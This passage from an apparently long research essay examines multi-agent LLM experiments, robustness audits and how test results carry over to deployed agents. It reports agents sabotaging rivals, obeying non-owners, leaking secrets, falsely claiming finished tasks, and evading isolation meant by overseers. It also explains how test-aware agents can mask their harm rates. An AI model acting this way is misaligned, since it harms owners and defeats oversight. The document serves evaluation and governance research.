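Sonnet 4.6's behavior depended heavily on the setting. It committed no crimes in Emergence World, but in Anthropic's codebase experiment it sabotaged its rivals, and most of its episodes ended by force or never settled. The town in Emergence World had explicit rules against harming others, and its agents' aims didn't necessarily conflict. The codebase agents had incompatible orders and, as far as Anthropic reports, no rule about what to do if someone else was working on the same program. Either experiment alone would be misleading about the model. Gemini 3 Flash was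 more consistent: it committed crimes in the town and often launched nuclear strikes in Payne's crises.

Comparisons between model generations are easier to interpret when the task stays the same, and Anthropic provides several of this kind. In the largest of its game-building groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but got few of them accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of theirs accepted, largely by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Judged by acceptance rate alone, all three newer models would have looked like good collaborators.

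In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

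Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't come naturally with greater intelligence, but its results for Mythos 5 are more encouraging. That model did far better than older ones at sharing facts and at ending the codebase conflict. Newer models differ from older ones in training as well as ability, though, so these comparisons can't show which brought the improvement. Anthropic was also testing its own models, so the results don't show how other companies' models would perform.

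Payne offers a little evidence on whether models behave consistently across games. He and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had earlier run tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the previous generation of models, which made nearly 32,000 decisions. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when others took advantage of them. Payne sees the same styles in his simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games fits that description, but its behaviour under a deadline does not.

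## Testing whether an experimental result carries over

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in Payne's games with and without a deadline, so a result can fail to carry over even between two versions of one experiment. Whether it carries over to deployed agents is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result from one setting holds in another. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) ask, for example, whether an agent that is greedy in a stylised prisoner's dilemma will also be greedy in a complex negotiation over real resources. Researchers can begin to test this by changing features of the experiment, with the least expensive changes first.

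### Simulating people and studying agents

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for people, while others study how the models themselves behave. The same experiment can be poor evidence for one purpose and good evidence for the other.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that a language model tends to act as an "average persona", whatever character the prompt gives it. In one number-choosing game, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people did (33, 50 and 66) but chose the rest much less often. Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, fewer than half explicitly checked how varied the agents' behaviour was, and most of those found less variety than among people. This makes a crowd of such agents a poor model of a human crowd. But if a company deploys a thousand copies of one model, the deployed agents will also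 be alike, and a good experiment should reproduce that similarity.

When researchers study the agents themselves, the model they test may be the one in use, but at least three other things may differ. The task may differ, because a game with two moves is much simpler than a shared codebase. The context may differ too, including the agent's instructions, tools, memory and partners. The incentives may also differ, since points in a game aren't the same as a user's money. Reid and colleagues recommend configuring agents in a simulation exactly as they will be in deployment, because they think anyone who rewords the prompt or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent.

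### Wording and roles

The easiest test is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the web-service game. The prompt described each player as strategic and out to maximise its payoff. The agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when this description was written as a paragraph, but only 23.0 per cent when it was written as a descriptive bullet list. The researchers ran each version 30 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

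The largest gap between any two formats varied by model. It was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms or in terms of risk moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19.3 points, but changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds moved it by only up to 6.2.

A 75-point shift nearly invalidates a simulation of people, because the cooperation rate then reflects the formatting more than anyone's willingness to cooperate. In a study of agents, the shift is itself a finding, since real users and companies write prompts in many formats. A company with one fixed prompt should test that prompt, but a claim about AI agents in general requires testing a range of prompts like those in use.

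The next step is to change the agents' names and roles while keeping the payoffs. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had language models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. Each player had two options, such as polluting or producing cleanly, and chose without seeing the others' choices. In 41 scenarios, all four taking the green option was an equilibrium. In the other 12, all four taking the harmful option was an equilibrium, a "tragedy of the commons". Manoranjan and Gaikwad ran every scenario with and without a description of each role's motives, and with and without a table of payoffs.

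In the 12 tragedy scenarios, when the models saw the payoff table and had no role description, Qwen2.5-32B reached the harmful equilibrium in 90 per cent of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65 per cent. With a role description, or without the table, both rates were at or near zero. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did not reach it under any condition. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that an assigned identity can override incentives.

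In the other 41 scenarios, Qwen2.5-32B's success rate in reaching the green equilibrium without role descriptions fell from 96.1 to 16.6 per cent when it saw the payoff table. If the models followed incentives once they had no role to play, seeing the payoffs should have helped. Qwen may have misread the table of 16 outcomes, or acted selfishly whatever the table rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that role descriptions change these models' choices, but not that incentives determine those choices when the descriptions are removed. It also tested only fairly small models playing a single round, and the players kept titles such as "Industrialist" throughout, so a test with neutral names has yet to be done.

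Deployed agents usually have a role, such as negotiating for a buyer. An experiment with anonymous players could therefore miss a large influence on how deployed agents behave.

### Other models and other partners

A result about one model may not hold for its competitors or its successor. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People average about 37 per cent when they play a single round. The models behaved much more alike in games of pure competition or coordination.

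Cooperation fell between versions of OpenAI's Mini models and rose between versions of Google's Flash models. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 per cent, while Flash went from 8.3 per cent in version 2.0 to 56.8 per cent in version 3. Size also matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. This is a mistake, because by these figures defection would less than double, from about 50 to 94 per cent. The advice to test again after an upgrade is still sound.

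Affonso's most and least cooperative models differ by 70 points, and a change of format shifted GPT-5.2's result by 75 points. The models might therefore rank quite differently under another prompt, so it is worth varying the model and the wording together.

Testers should also vary the number and mix of agents. Ye and colleagues repeated their comparison of formats with a single language model playing against four simple programs, including tit-for-tat. Changing the format from a paragraph to a bullet list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the programs, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek. One likely reason for the increase is that a copy responds to defection by defecting, so a small early difference can grow. Testing an agent without other language models can therefore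 understate how much its behavior will vary when it interacts with them.

They also simulated a social network of 100 agents. Describing the agents in prose instead of bullet points clearly changed how much agents with similar opinions clustered together on GPT-5.2, but hardly changed it on Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither experiment increased the number of agents step by step, so they can't show at what size a group starts to behave differently. Neither experiment put different models in the same group. Akkil and colleagues' simulated towns suggest that this also matters, because agents there behaved differently when they shared a town with other models.

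### Longer runs and fixed-depth play

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 per cent of Affonso's opening rounds and more than half the time in every round up to the ninth. In the tenth and last round it never cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in that round, although nobody could punish it for defecting. Anyone who had watched only the first nine rounds would have missed this difference. Besides running enough rounds, a test should announce its end if the deployed agents' job has a known last step, but not if they will do business indefinitely.

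In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) asked whether models adjust as a game goes on. One way to measure how far ahead a player thinks is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to average 50 picks 33, one who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium. The number of steps a player takes is their depth of reasoning. People's choices spread over several depths and average about 37. In Teo's tests of the Qwen 2.5 family, each model kept to one or two numbers.

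Teo then used a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each token placed in a common pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group gains 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People start by giving about half their tokens, and in the data Teo used they then gave 0.91 tokens less each round. Average contributions rose slightly for models of every size. The 32B model gave between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as expected from the folk theorem. But when Teo told it that it was the last round, it kept giving its usual amount in all but one setting.

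Teo concludes that these models play at a fixed depth, meaning that they recall how people usually treat that kind of game and stick to it without working out what to do in each round. The steady contributions are weak evidence for this, because four copies that start at similar levels and match one another have little reason to change. Their behavior in the last round is better evidence. But Teo's paper is a working draft about one family of models, and the Gemini models in Affonso's study did change course at the end, so fixed-depth play may be a feature of older or smaller models.

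The finding also shows why it matters how a model arrives at its behaviour. Someone who saw only that the 32B model cooperated more when the game had no fixed end could have concluded that the threat of retaliation kept it cooperating. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the general point with a slide rule, which multiplies correctly but not in the way most people do. They therefore object to testing interventions on a simulation that merely reproduces an outcome. Suppose a company plans to stop its agents from keeping records of past dealings. Cooperation should collapse if the threat of retaliation sustains it, but may continue if the agents merely recall that long games call for cooperation. The company can check by removing the records in a test first.

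### Adding an authority and hiding the test

To test whether agents do harm because nobody governs them, researchers have to repeat the experiment with an authority in place. Doing this in two stages, first announcing a rule and then enforcing it, helps show whether agents stop flooding a service because they were told to or only because they face a fine. The difference matters because a deployed system may have only the rule or only the penalty.

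Few experiments make this comparison. Zhang and Shang came close when they compared leaders who controlled the work with leaders who held only the title. Teo added a stage in which players could pay to penalise one another. This raises contributions among people, but Teo describes it as "inert" among the models, which also penalised players who had contributed. Punishment by fellow players differs from punishment by a common authority, which the models might still obey. But the result is a reason not to assume that remedies that work on people will work on agents.

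The last check is whether the agents recognise the test. Many experiments make this easy by telling the model that it is playing a game and using payoffs that appear in textbooks. Wu and colleagues warn that a model can work out which scenario it is in, and use what it already knows about it, even after researchers have removed the identifying details. It might then repeat a textbook answer, or behave better than usual because it takes the situation for an evaluation.

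An experiment can understate the harm an agent will do once deployed if the agent behaves better when it believes it is being tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent does harm in 1 per cent of the encounters it believes are tests and in 10 per cent of the others. If it recognises 80 per cent of test runs, the experiment will show a harm rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent. The deployed rate will be 10 per cent, provided that the agent doesn't mistake real work for a test.

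To check whether agents behave differently when they suspect a test, researchers can give them the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once as routine work. They can also search the agents' written reasoning for signs of suspicion. Reid and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision, so an agent that never mentions a test may still have behaved as if it were in one.

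### The call for robustness audits

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), who compared the prompt formats, want checks like these to become routine. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, they argue that a claim should be no stronger than its audit supports. A study that only suggests a possibility should show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, model or random seed. A study that claims to explain a result should also vary the agents, their memory and the rules of interaction. Policy advice needs the most thorough audit, because readers may treat simulated effects as forecasts.

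The tests separate changes to the simulated system from changes to how the prompt presents it. If clustering disappears when researchers rewire a social network, the claim may still hold for some networks, and the author should say which. If clustering disappears when they replace bullet points in the prompt with prose, the result depends on how they wrote the simulation. On an audit card, authors would record the claim, the changes they chose and what would count as preserving the claim, then report whether the result was robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

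Ye and colleagues answer several objections. One is that every method is sensitive to something, and they reply that other fields have developed standard ways to deal with this. Another is the cost, and they reply that nobody has to test everything and that authors should concentrate on the choices that bear on their claim.

The number of runs needed may be a bigger problem than this reply suggests. With five features and three versions of each, changing one feature at a time takes 11 set-ups, or 330 runs at 30 runs each. Testing every combination takes 243 set-ups and 7,290 runs. The shorter audit can miss effects that appear only when features change together. In the tragedy scenarios, removing the role descriptions or showing the payoffs changed almost nothing on its own, but doing both moved Qwen2.5-32B to 90 per cent. The result would therefore have looked robust in an audit that started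 with roles and hidden payoffs and changed one feature at a time.

Audits can also give conflicting results. In the position paper, GPT-5.2 agents clustered more when they saw more posts, while changing how often they were active made no significant difference. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the same team found the reverse. The team may have varied these settings by different amounts in the two papers, but audits should be repeated, like other experiments.

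### The case for simulations within limits

Other researchers think the method deserves more trust, provided that authors keep to what it can do. Anthis and colleagues argued in 2025 that simulations with language models are a promising research method. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, set out limits for four uses:

- **Games and role-play:** language-model agents work well where a plausible story matters more than accuracy.
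- **Exploring ideas:** they are defensible if the pattern survives new random seeds, paraphrased prompts and other models, and if evidence could prove it wrong.
- **Explaining causes:** researchers should use a language model only as one part of a simulation whose other rules they can inspect.
- **Precise forecasts:** current methods don't support them.

These limits are stricter than they may seem. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate did not hold up when the prompt was reformatted in a way meant to preserve its meaning, so it arguably wouldn't qualify even for exploring ideas. Wu and colleagues leave more room for claims about groups. They cite a simulation in which fairly uniform language-model agents produced segregated neighbourhoods, much as the coins in Schelling's model do. If the claim is only that segregation can arise from simple preferences, it hardly matters that the agents are less varied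 than people.

This is a convincing defence of simulations as a source of hypotheses about people, but the limits are different when the agents themselves are the subject. One good reason to distrust a simulated election is that language models are standing in for the voters. A company testing the agents it will deploy doesn't have that problem, but its forecasts still depend on how the prompts are worded and how often its agents will meet each kind of situation.

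### From a test result to a deployed rate

Suppose a test records 2 failures in 120 runs, about as many as the Mythos 5 episodes in Anthropic's codebase experiment that didn't end in a truce. The observed rate is 1.7 per cent. A standard way to allow for chance is the Wilson interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a failure rate p in n runs, its ends are

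(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Here it runs from about 0.5 to 6 per cent. But this range covers only the luck of 120 runs under the conditions of the test. Deployed agents will also meet other conditions, so the rate that matters is a sum over kinds of encounter:

deployed rate = (share of encounters of kind 1 × harmful rate in kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × harmful rate in kind 2) + …

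The table shows this calculation for a company whose coding agents sometimes receive conflicting instructions. All the inputs are invented except the 2 failures in 120.

| Kind of encounter | Share of encounters | Harmful rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict with another agent | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Conflict with a copy of the same model | 8% | 1.7% (2 in 120) | 0.13% |
| Conflict with a different model | 2% | 30% | 0.60% |
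| **All encounters** | **100%** | | **0.82%** |

The test measured only the rate in the middle row, and that row accounts for less than a sixth of the total. We can now change one input at a time and see how much the total changes.

| Change | Deployed rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Rate against copies at the bottom of the Wilson interval | 0.7% |
| Rate against copies at the top of the Wilson interval | 1.2% |
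| An older model that fails in 60% of conflicts with copies | 5.5% |
| Conflicts with a different model make up 20% of encounters, and encounters without conflict 72% | 6.2% |

Sampling error changes the estimated deployed rate by less than half a percentage point, while a different model or a different mix of encounters changes it by about five points. If the company did ten times as many runs and saw 20 failures in 1,200, the Wilson interval would narrow to 1.1 to 2.6 per cent, but the last two rows would hardly change.

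Other inputs could reverse this. If nine encounters in ten were conflicts with copies, the width of the Wilson interval would matter a good deal. The figure for an older model is plausible, though, because most of the older models' episodes in the codebase experiment ended by force or never settled. The shares of encounters are harder to defend because no laboratory experiment can supply them. They depend on who deploys agents and what those agents do.

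### Safety factors

Reid and colleagues suggest a simpler way to allow for the gap between a simulation and the real world, by multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of 5, a rate of 1.7 per cent becomes about 8 per cent. They advise a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger one for a complex setting. This usefully makes people admit that a simulation may be too optimistic, and a company can do it without knowing how often each kind of encounter occurs.

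The weakness is that nobody knows what the factor should be. Engineers can base a bridge's safety factor on long experience of how steel fails, but no such record exists for AI agents, and Reid and colleagues leave the choice to judgement. In the invented example, the deployed rate of 0.8 per cent is half the measured rate, so the right factor is 0.5. If there are more conflicts between different models, the deployed rate is 6.2 per cent and the right factor is 3.7. Choosing the right factor therefore requires the information that the factor was supposed to replace.

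Multiplication also gives poor estimates when the measured failure rate is zero or high. If a test records no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the factor, although 0 failures in 120 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent. Multiplying the upper limit of the Wilson interval would be safer. If the failure rate is high, the estimate can be impossible, as when 30 per cent multiplied by 5 gives 150 per cent.

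A company can get some evidence for the factor by testing in stages. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with simple simulations, then moving to an isolated copy of the real system, a small pilot, and finally full deployment with monitoring. If failures are four times as common in the pilot as in the simulation, a factor below 4 would be hard to justify for the next similar system. Even 4 may be too low, because people tend to watch a pilot more closely than the finished product and may step in before the agents' conflicts become visible. Reid and colleagues also wrote their advice for a single organisation that controls all its agents. On the open web, a company can't run a pilot with every outside agent that its own agents will meet.

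## Using records of deployed agents as a comparison

Some AI agents have already interacted with agents that belong to strangers, and records of those interactions could cover what a company's own pilot can't. But these records can test a model of anarchy only if the agents had little or no common authority over them. We can check this by asking who made and enforced the rules, who watched the agents, and who could have stopped them. In every case, developers had also trained the language models to behave in certain ways, and the people running the agents were still subject to the law.

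### Who controls an agent on Moltbook

Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, provides by far the largest record. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, collected 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents from the site's opening in late January 2026 to mid-June.

The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that an owner installs a Moltbook add-on, and the agent then downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it. The agent looks at recent posts and may comment on one or write its own. The owner also writes files that set the agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that such an agent is more like a "programmable persona" than an independent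 actor.

The checklist gives the site a good deal of power over how agents behave. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to the site's instructions in its first 40 days. Limits on how often agents could post and filters on what they could post changed behaviour immediately. Advice to stay on topic or upvote good posts had no visible effect until the site made it a step in the checklist. In March, a redesign of the checklist halved the number of daily posts.

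Moltbook has a common authority, though a lax one. Agents published passwords and discussed ways to attack computers, and much of this stayed up. The site did act against some abuse. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts had together produced 32 per cent of all comments, and that their share fell to 0.5 per cent after the site intervened.

### How much of Moltbook people wrote

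The site bans human posts. Mazarr considers many of the exchanges authentic, but notes that some people posed as agents from the start. An early security flaw also let people post as any agent.

Li tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, but a person can prompt it at any moment, which makes the intervals less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1. Li classified accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this test and 54.8 per cent were human-influenced.

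Li checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log their agent in again. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This shows that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write the posts. An agent on a laptop that its owner closes at night would also post irregularly. And as Li acknowledges, a person can have an agent post advertisements on a regular schedule. The 15.3 per cent is a rough estimate of the share of accounts that posted on a regular schedule, and we shouldn't treat it as the share of genuine agents.

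Owners also kept influencing their agents after the first weeks. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 more, mostly to learn how some agents stayed original while the rest grew repetitive. Owners of the more original agents tended to supply unusual material from their own lives and change it when the agent got stuck.

Records of deployed agents are still useful when humans steered the agents, because deployed agents normally work for somebody. A shopping agent, for example, has an owner who tells it what to buy. The comparison with models of agents without oversight depends more on whether the agent chose its own replies once it started interacting with another agent, which public posts usually don't show.

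### Few lasting ties

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to a discussion they had started. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. The 22 per cent figure is for people following each other on Twitter rather than replying to each other, but the range for Reddit starts at 30 per cent. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook directly with Reddit and also finds that most exchanges on Moltbook are one-way.

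The agents had little influence on one another either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the agents hardly adjusted what they wrote in response to votes or replies. No account kept a leading position for long, and the agents had no shared view of which accounts mattered.

In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 of the site's forums for about 18 weeks and found that the forums' vocabularies grew steadily more distinct. But long-standing members didn't change how they wrote. Newcomers arrived already writing much like the forum they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. Someone looking only at the forum averages could have mistaken this sorting for agents learning local norms.

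These researchers also found that the site as a whole became more varied, whereas Lai and colleagues found that agents became slightly more alike. Both can be right, because Lai and colleagues compared each post with the five most similar posts by other agents, while the forum study compared posts drawn at random. If agents form tight clusters that move apart, each agent gets closer to its nearest neighbours and further from agents in other clusters. The two teams also studied different samples of agents, so clustering may not fully explain the difference.

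Open conflict was very rare. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified only 0.01 per cent of the links between messages as disagreement. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found that negative posts attracted more replies than others, but most of these replies were neutral and the negativity rarely spread.

This isn't evidence against models that predict conflict under anarchy, because an agent gets no reward for taking part in Moltbook and a rival usually has nothing it could take. Moltbook is better evidence about what agents do when they have an audience and nothing at stake. The lack of reciprocity doesn't refute the folk theorem either, because that theorem applies to players who remember one another and care about later rounds. Researchers disagree about whether these agents have a memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues say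 that it doesn't last from one session to the next, but *When Agents Talk* describes a memory file that each owner can set up.

### Agents with real accounts and tools

The stakes were higher in *Agents of Chaos*, a study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. In February 2026 they gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, chat channels, lasting memory and wide control over their own virtual machines. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, and many tried to make them fail.

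The study's timeline lists sixteen cases, of which eight are harmful, four are labelled "community" and four "defensive". Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave away sensitive information and used up computing resources. One disabled its own email to keep a secret for someone who wasn't its owner, without making sure the secret was gone. Several reported they had finished a task when they hadn't. Some of the researchers' attacks failed.

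The agents rarely started anything themselves. Even when told to act independently, they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. The set-up also let strangers contact the agents directly, against OpenClaw's security advice. Owners who follow that advice should see fewer failures of this kind, though some won't.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 organised through their own message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

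The table shows who filled each of the four roles in these records.

| Role | Moltbook | *Agents of Chaos* | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | The site and each owner | Each owner, but agents could edit their own instructions | OpenAI |
| Monitor | Anyone could read the posts, but few objected to them | Owners and researchers, through shared chat channels | OpenAI, which kept transcripts |
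| Enforcer | The site, for posting limits but not for much harmful content | Owners could withdraw access, but agents often obeyed other people | OpenAI, but its barriers between agents failed |
| Person able to halt the agents | Each owner, and the site for everyone | Each owner | OpenAI |

In each record, somebody filled every role at least in part. *Agents of Chaos* and OpenAI's test each took place inside a single organisation, so they fall under singular governance in the scheme that Reid and colleagues drew up for the Australian government. Moltbook looks more like federated governance, because the site sets one framework for agents with different owners. None of the three comes from an open environment, the tier closest to anarchy. People who want to test Hobbes can at least look at stateless societies. These records of AI agents are useful for showing what can happen when an authority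 is careless or its controls fail, but they don't show what happens when there is no authority.

In their scheme, Reid and colleagues also identify who can act on each risk. A single organisation can change the rules for all its agents. Under federated governance, it has to rely partly on the shared agreement. In an open environment, it can protect only its own side and should distrust an unknown agent until it has verified what it can. However, the scheme was written for organisations and doesn't directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents, which probably make up much of Moltbook.

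### Whether an open network is a society

Lee and colleagues deny that an open network of agents is a society. They say a society needs shared rules, autonomy, sustained large-scale interaction, and members with their own objectives. Agents on the open web lack the shared rules. High-frequency trading programs have rules but little autonomy, so Lee and colleagues regard their market as a society of the firms that run them. Moltbook has the scale, but they find only limited evidence that its agents have their own objectives or make their own decisions.

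Other researchers use the word "society" more loosely. Li, Li and Zhou call Moltbook a society, although they find that its members hardly affect one another. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that institutions can also emerge from interaction, without anyone designing them.

The disagreement is partly about the word "society", but how researchers define it can affect what they study. If a population counts as a society only once it has rules, people who study only societies will never observe whether agents without rules develop some, which is one of the main things a model of anarchy is supposed to show. Lee and colleagues themselves suggest a way around this when they recommend making each of the four properties adjustable. An experiment could then start with no rules and add them gradually.

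Törnberg proposes similar experiments. He argues that making each agent safe isn't enough, because the same agents can produce very different results under different institutions. He offers seven principles for designing these institutions, including that agents should contribute to what they use, their errors should be correctable, and people should set their overall purposes. In a journal for AI researchers, for example, an operator might have to earn credits by reviewing other papers before submitting one. Törnberg would test such rules by placing matched populations of agents under different ones. If only the rules differ, a difference in the results is good evidence that the rules caused it.

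Moltbook's checklist gives the proposal some support, since behaviour changed when the instructions did. But Moltbook's agents execute that checklist automatically, and agents that can ignore a rule may respond differently. Törnberg also accepts that principles drawn from human institutions may not work for agents. A bad reputation does little to restrain an agent whose owner can replace it with a fresh copy, so he wants every agent to be traceable to a person or organisation responsible for it.

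A larger difficulty is that someone needs the power to set up the institution. The operator of a platform or a journal has that power, but nobody has it on the open web. Reid and colleagues describe the alternative as polycentric governance, in which participants voluntarily adopt common standards and build shared infrastructure. Careless or hostile operators can decline to join, but the standards may still help because participants can refuse to deal with operators who haven't adopted them.

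### Why incident reports give no rate

Half the cases in *Agents of Chaos* were harmful, but that share isn't a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for failures and chose which cases to write up. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example. They say plainly that they weren't trying to estimate how often agents fail.

Almost every collection of incidents has the same problem, because nobody writes a report when two agents book a meeting without trouble. Suppose we know of 20 harmful encounters. The harmful rate is 0.2 per cent if there were 10,000 encounters in all, but 0.00002 per cent if there were 100 million. The reports would be the same in both cases, so we can't work out which rate is right by reading them more carefully.

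Selection can also hide harm. A company may not notice that its agent has overpaid, or may prefer not to publicise it, so there could be many more than 20 harmful encounters. We therefore can't assume that the true rate is lower than the reports make it seem.

Public attention is another kind of selection, as the Moltbook posts that made headlines were about conscious machines and a new religion. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. Full collections of the site's posts are much better evidence because they include the dull ones. Researchers can also use them to calculate rates for the site, such as the 10 per cent of posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues found marked as spam, but those rates can't be applied to agents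 that trade or share files.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. The logs would give a fuller count of failures, and the investigations a better idea of their causes. To turn the count into a rate, companies would also have to record how many encounters ended without an incident.

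### Records that would give a rate

First, whoever keeps the records has to decide what counts as one encounter. If two agents exchange 200 messages and agree on a harmful deal, that is one failure in one negotiation but one failure in 200 messages. A whole negotiation or task is usually the better unit, because that is what the owner has delegated. For each encounter, a useful record would include:

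- **The kind of encounter:** what the agents were doing, whether their goals conflicted, and what was at stake.
- **The agents:** which models they ran on, whether they had the same owner, and whether they could remember earlier dealings.
- **The oversight:** who set the rules, who was watching, who could impose a penalty, and who could stop the agents.
- **The outcome:** harmful, harmless or unknown, with a later check for harm that takes time to appear.

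Without the "unknown" category, people may record every encounter that drew no complaint as harmless. The details about oversight would let researchers compare similar encounters with and without an enforcer, which none of the three records above allows.

A platform could check a random sample of encounters instead of examining them all. Suppose it hosts 10 million encounters a month and checks 3,000. If none is harmful, the upper limit of the Wilson interval used for the laboratory tests is still about 0.13 per cent, or nearly 13,000 harmful encounters a month. The sample would also include few encounters of rare kinds, such as about three with conflicting goals if these make up one in a thousand. The platform should therefore take a separate, larger sample of conflicts, then weight the harm rate for each kind of encounter by its share of all encounters, as in the deployed-rate calculation.

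Public code repositories come closest to providing such a count. The GitHub study in the opening section counted cases where one AI product reviewed another's work, whether or not anything went wrong. To get a rate of harm, researchers would have to track how many of the reviewed changes later caused trouble. Because maintainers can reject a change, that rate would apply to agents under an authority.

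Collecting these records is simplest for an organisation that runs all the agents, since it can log both sides of every encounter. In a federated arrangement, participants can make logging a condition of joining. In an open environment, which is closest to anarchy, each owner sees only their own agent's side and may not know who owns the other. Agents there will be the hardest to count until operators build shared identity systems and logs. Reid and colleagues therefore treat these as foundations for other controls.
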